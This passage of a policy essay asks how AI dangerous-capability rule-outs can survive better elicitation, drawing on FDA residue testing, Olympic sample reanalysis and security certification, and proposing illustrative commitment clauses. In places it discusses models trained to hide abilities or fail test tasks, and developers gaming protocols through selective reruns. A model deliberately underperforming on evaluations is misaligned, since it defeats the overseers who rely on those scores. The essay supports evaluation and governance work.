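As chemists learned to detect smaller amounts of drug residue, meat that had passed an older test could fail a newer one even though it was no more dangerous. It was also impossible to prove that meat had literally "no residue", because no test can rule out a single remaining molecule. For a time, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held that it should generally adopt the best available method, so a drug's approval could depend on progress in chemistry.

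In 1987, the FDA redefined "no residue" in terms of risk. It would find "no residue" if the concentration in people's total diet stayed below the level at which the highest lifetime cancer risk in test animals was 1 in 1 million. A laboratory could detect a smaller trace without affecting the drug's approval.

The Justice Department rejected this definition in 1995, concluding that the proviso does not apply if an approved method detects any residue, however harmless. Under the same opinion, the FDA could still refuse a drug if no method was sensitive enough to detect the risky level, and it did not have to adopt a more sensitive method just because one existed. The FDA deleted its risk-based definition in 2002 to comply with the opinion.

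The current text of *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (Code of Federal Regulations, 1987) bases the required sensitivity of the test on a level of risk. The FDA first calculates the concentration that corresponds to a 1-in-1-million risk of cancer. It then chooses a marker, a residue that laboratories can measure in one tissue, and works out how much of the marker would indicate that concentration. The company must supply a method whose limit of detection is no higher than that amount. "No residue" means that the marker is below the method's limit of detection. The FDA publishes the method in full.

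Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk level corresponds to 2 micrograms of marker per kilogram of meat and that the approved method detects 1 microgram or more. The last column shows what would happen if the FDA approved a method ten times as sensitive.

| Marker in the meat (micrograms per kg) | 1987 definition | Current rule, approved method detects 1 | Current rule, approved method detects 0.1 |
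|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | No residue | No residue | No residue |
| 0.5 | No residue | No residue | Residue |
| 1.5 | No residue | Residue | Residue |
| 2.5 | Residue | Residue | Residue |

Under the current rule, an amount above the risk level cannot count as "no residue", and a new method has no legal effect until the FDA approves it. The rule also gives companies little reason to offer a method more sensitive than it requires, since greater sensitivity could only make approval harder.

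The arrangement depends on two things that AI evaluators lack. The FDA can use animal experiments to convert a concentration into an estimated cancer risk, but nobody can convert a virology test score into the probability of an attack. Chemists can also establish a limit of detection by adding a known amount of a substance to a sample and checking whether the method detects it. The nearest equivalent for elicitation is an experiment on a model trained to hide an ability, but this gives no reliable detection limit because the recovery rate depends on the hiding method.

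Sticking to an approved method is also safer in food testing than in model evaluation. A more sensitive chemical test doesn't change the meat, but a better scaffold can increase the actual danger from a model because attackers can use it too. Evaluators who ignored a published scaffold because their rules named an older one would leave out part of the threat.

### Stored samples in sport

Anti-doping rules let laboratories reopen a negative result. Article 6.6 of the World Anti-Doping Agency's *World Anti-Doping Code 2021* (2021) lets the agency, or the organisation that collected a sample, order further analysis "at any time" after the sample has been reported as negative. A separate article limits how long officials have to notify the athlete of a violation. The 2015 version, quoted in the legal commentary *Prosecuting historic doping*, requires them to do so, or reasonably attempt to,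 "within ten years from the date the violation is asserted to have occurred", up from eight years previously.

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) has stored samples since the 2004 Games in Athens, according to the IOC's *Olympic Games Re-Analysis Programme*. The IOC (2017) gives the final figures for Beijing, and the International Testing Agency's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) gives those for London.

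| Games | Tests during the Games | Samples reanalysed | Violations found on reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing 2008 | 4,800 | 1,053 | 65 |
| London 2012 | About 5,000 | 2,727 | 73 |

The violations amount to 6.2 percent of the reanalysed samples from Beijing and 2.7 percent of those from London. These percentages don't show how common doping was, because officials chose samples partly by the risk of doping in particular sports and countries. For London, they also used findings from investigations. Weightlifting and athletics accounted for 64 of the 73 London cases.

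A test that laboratories did not have in 2012 revealed most of the London violations. It detects long-term metabolites, which the body produces as it breaks down steroids. The IOC withdrew 31 medals and reallocated 46. The second number is larger because removing a gold medallist can move the silver and bronze medallists up and give the fourth-place athlete a medal.

The London retests used the latest methods but looked for substances that were already banned in 2012, so the standard for athletes stayed fixed while the test improved. This is fairer than punishing athletes under a later list, and it makes a positive result easy to interpret because the sample and the rule haven't changed. By contrast, the tasks, software and statistics all changed between METR's successive measurements of Claude Opus 4.5.

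A negative result in 2012 meant that a laboratory had not found a banned substance with the methods it had then. Officials let the athlete keep the medal on that basis, but the rules allowed them to retest the sample, so a later positive result did not break any promise to the athlete. After the deadline, a negative result is final in practice, even if a better test could show that it was wrong. The deadline gives athletes some certainty and limits how long anyone has to store the samples.

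The same system was still producing cases in 2026. In January, the International Testing Agency (2026) announced that reanalysis of samples from the 2016 Games in Rio de Janeiro had produced a total of ten positive findings. Laboratories had reported the samples in the latest group of cases as negative in 2016, and most of the new results were due mainly to better methods. In one case, the sports court ruled on 18 September 2026, more than ten years after the athlete gave his sample on 12 August 2016. The International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges CAS ADD decision disqualifying results of wrestler Soslan Daurov* reports that he lost his 15th place. The case could still proceed because the ten-year limit applies to notifying the athlete, which the agency had done in time.

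Choosing when to retest is hard because each analysis uses up some of a limited urine sample. The IOC preferred to wait until new tests existed or the deadline was close, unless it had a particular reason to retest earlier. But waiting lets athletes who doped keep competing. Before the Rio Games, the IOC retested samples from Beijing and London, and 41 athletes who could have competed in Rio were suspended. The International Testing Agency (2023) planned to retest the Rio samples of still-active athletes first.

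Correcting a test result years later can't undo all the harm from the original error. Associated Press' *Medalist among 7 athletes caught doping in fresh tests from 2016 Rio* (2026) reports that one positive sample came from a sprinter who reached the women's 200 metres final. Ella Nelson of Australia was the fastest runner to miss that final, in the only Olympic event of her career. If the finding is upheld, officials can disqualify the sprinter, but they can't give Nelson the chance to run in the final.

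Storage would work better for AI in one respect. Testing does not use up a model's weights, so evaluators could try every new method as soon as it appeared. But a fair comparison also needs the original tasks, scaffold, settings and records of the runs.

The comparison with doping fails mainly because of timing and who holds the evidence. A doping violation is a past act, and a stored sample preserves the evidence until it is retested. A wrongly cleared model may be in use every day until the retest, so a ten-year deadline would allow far too much harm. The doping sample is also held by an agency that wants to find violations, whereas an AI developer usually holds the model's weights and may lose money if a retest finds a dangerous capability.

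### Attack potential and expiring certificates

Security certifiers face a problem closer to the one in AI, because their adversaries improve along with their tests. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems. Evaluators judge a product against attackers of a specified strength, so a certificate does not mean that nobody can break it. At the highest of five levels of vulnerability analysis, they must determine that the product is "resistant to attacks performed by an attacker possessing High attack potential". Lower levels refer to Moderate, Enhanced-Basic or Basic attack potential.

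The evaluation method that accompanies the standard measures attack potential in points. Evaluators score the time, expertise, inside knowledge of the product, access and equipment that an attack requires. An attack with a total of 9 or less is within reach of an attacker with Basic potential. The limits for Enhanced-Basic, Moderate and High are 13, 19 and 24.

For example, suppose an attack takes an expert up to a month, with restricted design documents, easy access to the product and specialised equipment. It scores

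4 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 4 = 18.

The attack requires Moderate potential, so the product can still pass at the Enhanced-Basic level but not at the Moderate one. Now suppose someone publishes a tool that lets a merely proficient person do the same in a day, with public information and ordinary equipment. The score becomes

0 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 4.

The same product now fails at every level. The description of the attacker has not changed, but an attacker who fits it can now carry out more attacks.

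The EU's certification scheme (Commission Implementing Regulation 2024/482) deals with this growth through time limits and reassessment. A certificate lasts at most five years unless the national authority approves a longer period. If new attacks appear, a laboratory can reassess an unchanged product, reusing earlier results that still apply and concentrating on vulnerability analysis. The certification body can then confirm or withdraw the certificate. The certificate holder must also analyse newly reported vulnerabilities, including the attack potential needed to exploit them.

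Making certificates expire does not help evaluators find an attack nobody has thought of. In *EUCLEAK* (2024), Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab showed how to extract a secret key from widely used Infineon security chips by measuring their electromagnetic emissions. The attack requires specialised equipment and physical access to the device. According to Roche, about 80 of the most demanding Common Criteria evaluations missed the flaw over 14 years. They probably kept missing it because each new evaluation drew on much the same knowledge of attacks.

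The scoring system resembles the proposal by Goemans and colleagues to test what an actor with given resources could elicit in a given time. However, a smart card is supposed to resist the attacker, while a model with a dangerous capability helps the attacker against someone else. Evaluators could score the effort needed to elicit the capability, but that score would not measure how much damage the attacker could then do.

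Five years is also far too long for AI. In the invented example of a model that scored 35 percent, falling token prices alone overturned the rule-out in three months. Some customers won't buy a product without a security certificate, so its holder has a commercial reason to renew it. But an AI developer could keep selling a model after its rule-out expired, unless a law or framework attached a consequence to the expiry.

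### What each device holds fixed

These fields use four approaches, each of which keeps something fixed while testing improves: an approved method, a level based on risk, stored evidence with a deadline, and a certificate that expires.

| Device | What stays fixed | What can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved method | The test that counts, until the authority replaces it | Scientific methods outside the rule | Officials may ignore a real danger that only a newer test finds |
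| Risk-based level | The amount of risk that the test must be able to detect | The method, if it is sensitive enough | Someone must be able to relate a measurement to risk |
| Stored evidence with a deadline | The sample and the rule that applied to it | The test, until the deadline | The harm may happen before the retest |
| Expiring certificate | The attacker's resources and the end date | Known attacks, and the outcome of a reassessment | The certificate may be wrong before it expires |

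These four approaches act on different parts of the earlier comparison between a score, C(M, E), and a threshold, T. An approved method fixes the elicitation, E, a risk-based level fixes T, and stored evidence preserves the model, M. An expiring certificate limits how long anyone may rely on the finding that C(M, E) < T for the kinds of elicitation it covers. A developer could therefore combine them in a commitment about AI testing, as the FDA's rule combines an approved method with a risk-based level.

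How these fields handle more sensitive tests also depends on who controls the process. A drug company proposes a detection method, but the FDA decides whether it is good enough. The International Testing Agency manages the stored Olympic samples, and a certification body can withdraw a certificate against the manufacturer's wishes. Under a voluntary AI framework, the developer chooses the method, sets the threshold, keeps the weights and decides when its determination has expired.

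## How can a commitment be worded so that it survives better tests?

A commitment can take some of these decisions away from the developer, or at least require the developer to make them before it knows the score. It could use a fixed protocol, a standard that follows the best methods, a standard based on what a stated actor could achieve, a margin below the threshold, or an expiry date. The invented model from earlier shows how these five designs differ. Testers measured 35 percent against a threshold of 60 percent. The relevant attacker could reach 57 percent today and, as tokens get cheaper, 69 percent in a year. No company or law uses the example clauses below.

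### A fixed protocol

> An illustrative clause reads, "The developer will run Protocol 1.0 on every new model before release. A model that scores below 60 percent has not reached the threshold."

The model passes with 35 percent and will still pass in a year, because the result under this clause doesn't depend on what attackers can do. This design is attractive because everyone knows in advance what the developer has to do. METR (2024) published an example protocol for testing whether models can carry out harmful tasks on their own. It wanted the protocol to be suitable for commitments, meaning that a developer could specify the test ahead of time and an outsider could check the result with few subjective judgements.

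Best-practice guidance from NAAIMES (2026), which Singapore's AI safety institute hosts, still refers readers to METR's protocol for testing agents, but some of the protocol's numbers are out of date. METR set the minimum token budget at twice the cost of having a human do the same task, partly because agents in 2024 made poor use of larger budgets. Models released since late 2025 do benefit from them. METR also suggested that a model with a time horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk. This may still be true, but it no longer helps with leading models, whose horizons are now many hours long.

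The main objection to a fixed protocol is that it rewards weak testing, since a developer that finds a better method has no reason to use it. An old test format can also hide progress. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59 percent when they had to choose one correct answer. When the test's designers asked the models to identify every correct answer, o1 scored 35 percent and o3 scored 44 percent. The easier format may have reached its ceiling, and a developer whose commitment was tied to it would have recorded no change between the two models.

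Developers can also train a model against a published protocol. Training on the answers raises the score and makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Training the model to fail particular tasks is the bigger problem for a rule-out. METR did not consider secret tasks a high priority, because a developer that wants a low score can get one more easily by putting little effort into elicitation. But METR made an exception for a model trained to fail the specific test tasks, since general elicitation might not reverse that training. A commitment can address both problems by requiring that the method be published and that an outsider keep the tasks secret.

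The developer gains from whatever the protocol leaves open. For example, the clause above doesn't specify how many times to run the test or which run counts, so a developer could repeat the test until it produced a low score.

### The best methods available

> *Illustrative clause.* The developer will test every model with state-of-the-art elicitation methods, and will test again when those methods improve materially.

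In the example, the better scaffold adds 10 points. If testers use it but keep their original token budget, they measure 45 percent. If they also match the attacker's budget, they measure 57. In a year, they could measure 45, 57 or 69 percent, depending on whether they use the original budget, ten times as many tokens or a hundred times as many. The clause doesn't specify whether a larger budget counts as a better method, so two developers could follow it and reach opposite conclusions about whether the model had reached the threshold.

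This ambiguity helps developers when they run the test, because they interpret the words first, but it later helps regulators and critics, because a method that few people had noticed may look obvious in hindsight.

A commitment can require developers to use the elicitation methods on a public list that is updated on fixed dates. This would let developers plan for changes. They can reasonably object that they cannot plan for an obligation that changes whenever somebody publishes a paper. A method would join the list only after it had raised scores by a stated amount on a comparable model. The list would exclude methods that another company keeps secret, since a developer cannot be expected to use those.

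AISI separates fixed practices from changing ones in its checklist for elicitation experiments. The checklist requires researchers to establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. AISI treats the more intuitive parts, such as designing prompts and scaffolds, as evolving norms, and has a working group to coordinate them. A commitment could likewise fix the experimental practices and let the list of techniques change.

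If the list is updated only on fixed dates, attackers can use a new method before testers have to. A quarterly list could be almost three months out of date, which is as long as the attacker in the example needs to reach the threshold. The commitment therefore also needs a way to bring a retest forward.

### What a stated actor could achieve

Goemans and colleagues propose asking what an actor with given resources could elicit from a model in a given time, rather than "what is the model capable of". They argue that a model's absolute limit is becoming harder to find, partly because testing large inference budgets and many scaffolds is expensive.

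> *Illustrative clause.* The developer will show that no team of three experienced engineers, with $10,000 for computation and access to published research, could get the model to 60 percent within two months of release.

To apply this clause, testers first work out what the team could buy and which methods it could find. They run the model under those conditions, which gives 57 percent, and add the improvement they expect during the period. Cheaper tokens add about one point a month, so the team would reach 59 percent after two months, and the developer could still just rule out the capability. Over a year, the team would reach 69 percent, and the developer could not rule it out. The length of the period therefore matters as much as the description of the actor.

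Stating the testing budget in dollars rather than tokens lets the test get stronger as token prices fall, without anyone rewriting the clause. A budget of $10,000 will buy more tokens, while a limit of 50 million tokens will each year be a smaller share of what attackers can afford.

The description of the attacker has to be specific. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, includes sample wording about an actor with about $15,000 in resources who is trying to synthesise a particular class of dangerous pathogen or toxin. A description like that lets an outsider check whether the testers spent enough, which a phrase like "a realistic attacker" doesn't.

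A clause that refers to "an actor" favors the developer because it could mean a typical actor, while the wording "no team" also covers the case where only one team succeeds. Suppose that 1,000 teams fit the description and each independently has a 0.1 percent chance of finding a method that takes the model past the threshold. A typical team will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If a successful team publishes its method, the others can use it too.

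Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that even with this standard, developers may be unable to anticipate everything users could elicit. Their example is a new way of combining a model's answers that let a small open model, Qwen3-4B, perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. To estimate accurately what a low-budget actor could do with Qwen3-4B, a developer would have needed to foresee this method.

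Testing to this standard is expensive. METR designed its protocol for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars. Ten evaluations a year at $2 million each would cost $20 million, and METR thought much higher costs might be significant for the smallest frontier developers. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy with blanks for companies to fill in, limits the cost by starting with cheap benchmarks. A developer runs more intensive tests only if a model scores above conservative thresholds on those benchmarks or was specially trained on chemical or biological data.

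Strong testing can also be dangerous, as AISI's experience with live internet access shows. METR's template suggests that testers fine-tune a model to attempt harmful tasks, which may produce a version that someone could steal and misuse. For some threats, testers can instead use safe tasks that need similar skills. If they must still omit a method, they can measure its effect on harmless tasks and add that to the dangerous-capability score, although the effect may differ between subjects.

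### A margin below the threshold

> *Illustrative clause.* The developer will rule out the capability only if the model scores at least 20 points below the threshold.

This clause requires the model to score 40 percent or less. The model passes with 35, although the attacker is only 3 points from the threshold. A margin of 22 points would cover what the attacker can do today, and a margin of 34 would cover what the attacker can do in a year. The developer would have had to know how weak its test was to choose the right margin.

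Better elicitation reduces the margin a developer needs. If testers measure 57 percent using the attacker's methods and budget, they need a margin of only 12 points to cover the next year, and the model clearly fails. Developers can therefore choose between cheap tests with a large margin and expensive tests with a small one. Cheap tests make sense for a model that scores close to zero.

Nobody knows how large the margin should be. METR recommends checking such estimates afterwards, by having another team try to improve the score and by comparing projected performance with what the model later achieves. A developer could use the results of these checks to set its margin. If five earlier scores had turned out to be too low by 6, 9, 11, 14 and 30 points, a margin of 14 points would have covered four of them. This is better than choosing a round number, although five cases are very few and future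 methods may bring larger gains than past ones.

A large margin will also flag some harmless models. The commitment can make these false alarms less serious by requiring further tests when a model exceeds the lower threshold. In a sample passage from McCaslin and colleagues, a score below 60 percent on a multiple-choice test is strong evidence that a model lacks a capability, whereas a higher score is only weak evidence that the model has it and leads to more testing.

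A margin can be worded ambiguously. If the threshold is a score of 60, "20 percent below the threshold" could mean 20 points lower, which is 40, or 20 percent lower, which is 48. A developer whose model scored 45 would be within the margin only under the second reading.

### An expiry date

> *Illustrative clause.* A determination that a model has not reached the threshold expires six months after the test. The developer must then retest the model or apply the safeguards required for models that have reached the threshold.

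After six months, the attacker in the example can reach 63 percent, so the determination will have been wrong for about three months by the time it expires. A shorter period would help only if the next test is stronger. If testers repeat the original test, they will measure 35 percent again and renew the determination.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* calls for a full evaluation at least every six months, to keep track of better elicitation methods. It also requires one for any model trained with at least four times as much effective compute as the last one evaluated. Because the template includes this compute trigger, the timing of evaluations doesn't depend entirely on a schedule chosen years earlier.

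The second sentence of the clause stops the developer from selling the model after its determination lapses. The six months run from the test because, if they ran from release, a developer that waited two months to release the model would be relying on eight-month-old evidence by the end of the period.

The table applies all five designs to the example, with two versions of some of them.

| Design | Result today | Result in a year |
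|---|---|---|
| Fixed protocol | Ruled out at 35% | Ruled out at 35% |
| Best methods, original token budget | Ruled out at 45% | Ruled out at 45% |
| Best methods, attacker's budget | Ruled out at 57% | Reached at 69% |
| Stated actor, two-month period | Ruled out, with 59% expected by the end | Reached at 69% |
| Stated actor, one-year period | Cannot be ruled out, with 69% expected by the end | Reached at 69% |
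| 20-point margin, original test | Ruled out, since 35% is below 40% | Ruled out, since 35% is below 40% |
| 34-point margin, original test | Cannot be ruled out, since 35% is above 26% | Cannot be ruled out, since 35% is above 26% |
| Six-month expiry, original test | Ruled out at 35% | Ruled out again at 35% |

The actor-based standard is the best starting point because it addresses the danger directly. The other designs can correct its weaknesses. A fixed list of basic methods stops testers from doing too little, regular updates add new methods, a margin allows for error, and an expiry date requires a reassessment.

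### The terms a full clause should settle

The commitment should identify the model version that testers use. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report whether that version is identical to the released model and, if it isn't, to estimate how far their capabilities differ. They accept that there is no established way to make this estimate, so the commitment should name a method, such as comparing scores on a benchmark where neither version is near the maximum. If there are several versions, METR advises using the one that performs best.

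**Minimum methods and budget.** A list of methods should be detailed enough for outsiders to judge how well testers applied them. For full marks under STREAM, a developer must report its token or time limits, sampling settings, fine-tuning data and prompt design. Reed and colleagues checked spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against the standard, and none gave full details of elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to withhold sensitive details if they share those details with an independent third party and publish a statement from that party.

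The resources a model gets during testing should suit the threat. For tasks where a single success would be dangerous, METR suggested giving the model roughly ten times the usual resources and letting it decide how to divide them among attempts. Testers can also check their elicitation methods on a model trained to hide an ability, as METR recommends.

A commitment can state when testers may stop developing their methods. Without such a rule, critics can always ask for more work, and a developer can stop as soon as it likes the score. In METR's guidelines, testers develop their methods on one set of tasks and measure the result on another. They can stop developing once they have fixed or allowed for all the spurious failures and dealt with every major type of failure. If new causes of failure keep appearing, they can instead stop after dealing with the five most important. An outsider can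 check this by reading the transcripts of failed runs.

METR thinks that if a developer's team cannot elicit much better performance from a model in a month, this is moderately good evidence that nobody else will without a large effort. But the team may have missed a simple trick, and general progress may soon make further improvement easy. METR therefore asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. This makes it harder for a team to fix some problems and quietly ignore others.

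The rule also needs to account for chance in test results. If a developer must be 95 percent confident that a model is below a threshold, METR tells the developer to keep running the tasks until the entire confidence interval is below the threshold, or to treat the model as above it. Testers have to correct for stopping early, because otherwise they could stop when a chance run of failures made the score misleadingly low.

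This is hard to meet when a score is near the threshold. With 100 independent tasks, a score of 57 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 47 to 67, so the developer could not rule out a true score of 60. It would need about 1,050 independent tasks for the interval to end below 60. Repeating the same 100 tasks would reduce the effect of variation between runs, but it would not show whether those tasks were unusually hard.

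A commitment needs to set dates for retests and name events that bring a retest forward, such as further training, a new elicitation method or a large fall in token prices. Someone has to watch the leaderboards, papers and forums where new methods appear. The developer may have a reason not to look very hard, so outsiders should also be able to report that a trigger has occurred.

Under METR's template, a developer that cannot rule out a capability has to put the required protections in place or halt development and deployment until it can. A commitment could apply the same default from the day a trigger for retesting occurs. This would give the developer a reason to finish the retest quickly, whereas it would benefit from delay if the old rule-out stayed in force until the retest was complete. The default cannot protect anyone once the weights are public, so a determination made before an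 open-weight release has to cover a much longer period.

METR's template gives the final determination to an internal committee and an outside organisation but doesn't cover disagreements between them. A commitment could treat the capability as not ruled out until they agree. They can also settle some disputes by experiment. METR's test of adequate elicitation is whether another team could quickly and predictably improve the score, so they could give a second team a month to try.

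METR warned that a developer whose model had reached a threshold would face intense pressure to design new evaluations that gave the result it wanted. The old test should therefore remain binding until independent experts have approved its replacement. Developers should also specify in advance which scores would change their conclusions. Reed and colleagues reviewed the three reports from 2025 and found no concrete statement of what would disprove the developer's conclusions.

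A developer that used every required method should not be in breach just because somebody later invents a better one. Otherwise, it would have a reason to discourage retests and hide their results. But this protection should not cover a developer that skipped a required method or declared that there were no easy improvements when it knew of one.

The commitment should require the developer to keep the original weights, tasks, scaffold, prompts, settings, scoring software and transcripts, so that testers can change one thing at a time in a retest. AISI has its researchers report negative results as well as positive ones, which would also show later testers what earlier ones tried. Weights and dangerous transcripts need strong security. If testers have fine-tuned a model on a harmful skill, it may be safer to keep the training recipe than the resulting model, though a rebuilt model could score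 slightly differently.

Tasks will also change over time. METR's example protocol uses a scoring method that lets evaluators add new ones without moving the threshold. It groups tasks into levels by the time they take a human, with each level covering tasks about four times as long as the one before. Testers average the success rates within each level and add up the averages to get L. They then calculate a time horizon in hours:

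H = 4ᴸ / 60

For example, success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on the first five levels, and zero on the rest, give L = 3.34 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours. Adding tasks to a level should make its average more precise without shifting it, provided the new tasks are as hard as the old ones. METR had not verified the method experimentally. When METR later changed its tasks, the change raised its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, though on a different scale. Testers should therefore still run the old and new sets side by side.

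### A worked clause

The following illustrative clause combines these terms. The amounts and periods are placeholders.

> 1. *Claim.* The developer may rule out the capability only if it shows that no team of three experienced engineers, with $10,000 for computation and access to published methods, could get the model to 60 percent on the agreed test within six months. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the period is three years.
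> 2. *Model.* Testers use the version the developer plans to release, without its training to refuse. They retest if later training raises the model's score on a named general benchmark by more than 2 points.
> 3. *Methods.* Testers use every method on a public list, which an independent body updates each quarter. They spend at least as much as the team in paragraph 1 could. If a method is too dangerous to use, they estimate its effect from harmless tasks and add that to the score.
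> 4. *Stopping.* Testers may stop when they have fixed every spurious failure and the five most important remaining causes of failure, and a second team has worked for 20 days without raising the score by more than 3 points.
> 5. *Calculation.* The developer takes the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval and adds the improvement it expects during the period in paragraph 1. If the total is 60 or more, it cannot rule out the capability.
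> 6. *Retesting.* A rule-out expires after six months, or earlier if a new public method raises a comparable model's score by at least 5 points or token prices fall twice as fast as the developer expected.
> 7. *Safeguards.* Within five days of expiry, the developer applies the safeguards for a model that has reached the threshold and keeps them in place until a new test rules out the capability.
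> 8. *Disputes.* Three evaluators with no other business with the developer decide whether the testing was adequate and whether a rule-out has expired. The developer has the burden of proof, and safeguards apply until the evaluators decide.
> 9. *Past conduct.* A later result can end a rule-out but does not by itself show a breach. The developer is in breach if it skipped a required method, hid a result or made a declaration it knew was false.
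> 10. *Records.* The developer keeps the weights, tasks, scaffold, prompts, settings, scoring software and transcripts until three years after it withdraws the model. An independent body keeps a set of unused tasks.

Under this clause, the original score of 35 percent would not count, because testers had neither the scaffold nor the larger budget. With both, they measure 57 percent. If the test has 600 independent tasks, the confidence interval extends about 4 points above that score. Cheaper tokens add another 6 points in six months. The total is 67 percent, so the developer cannot rule out the capability and has to apply the safeguards. On the example's assumptions, it applies them about three months before the attacker could reach the threshold.

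To pass, a model would have to score below about 50 percent under the same conditions. Suppose another model scores 45 percent, which gives a total of 55, so the rule-out is valid. Two months later, someone publishes a scaffold that adds 8 points to a comparable model's score. The rule-out expires, and safeguards begin within five days. If the scaffold also adds 8 points to this model's score and cheaper tokens have added 2, the retest gives 55 percent and a total of 65. The developer can no longer rule out the capability, but it has not broken its commitment.

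An open-weight release would be much harder to justify. If token prices kept falling at the same rate for three years, that would add 36 points to the model's score, so the model would have to score below about 20 percent at release. A forecast that far ahead is little more than a guess, and the developer supplies it. The evaluators in paragraph 8 could compare the forecast with the developer's earlier ones if the developer had kept a record of them.
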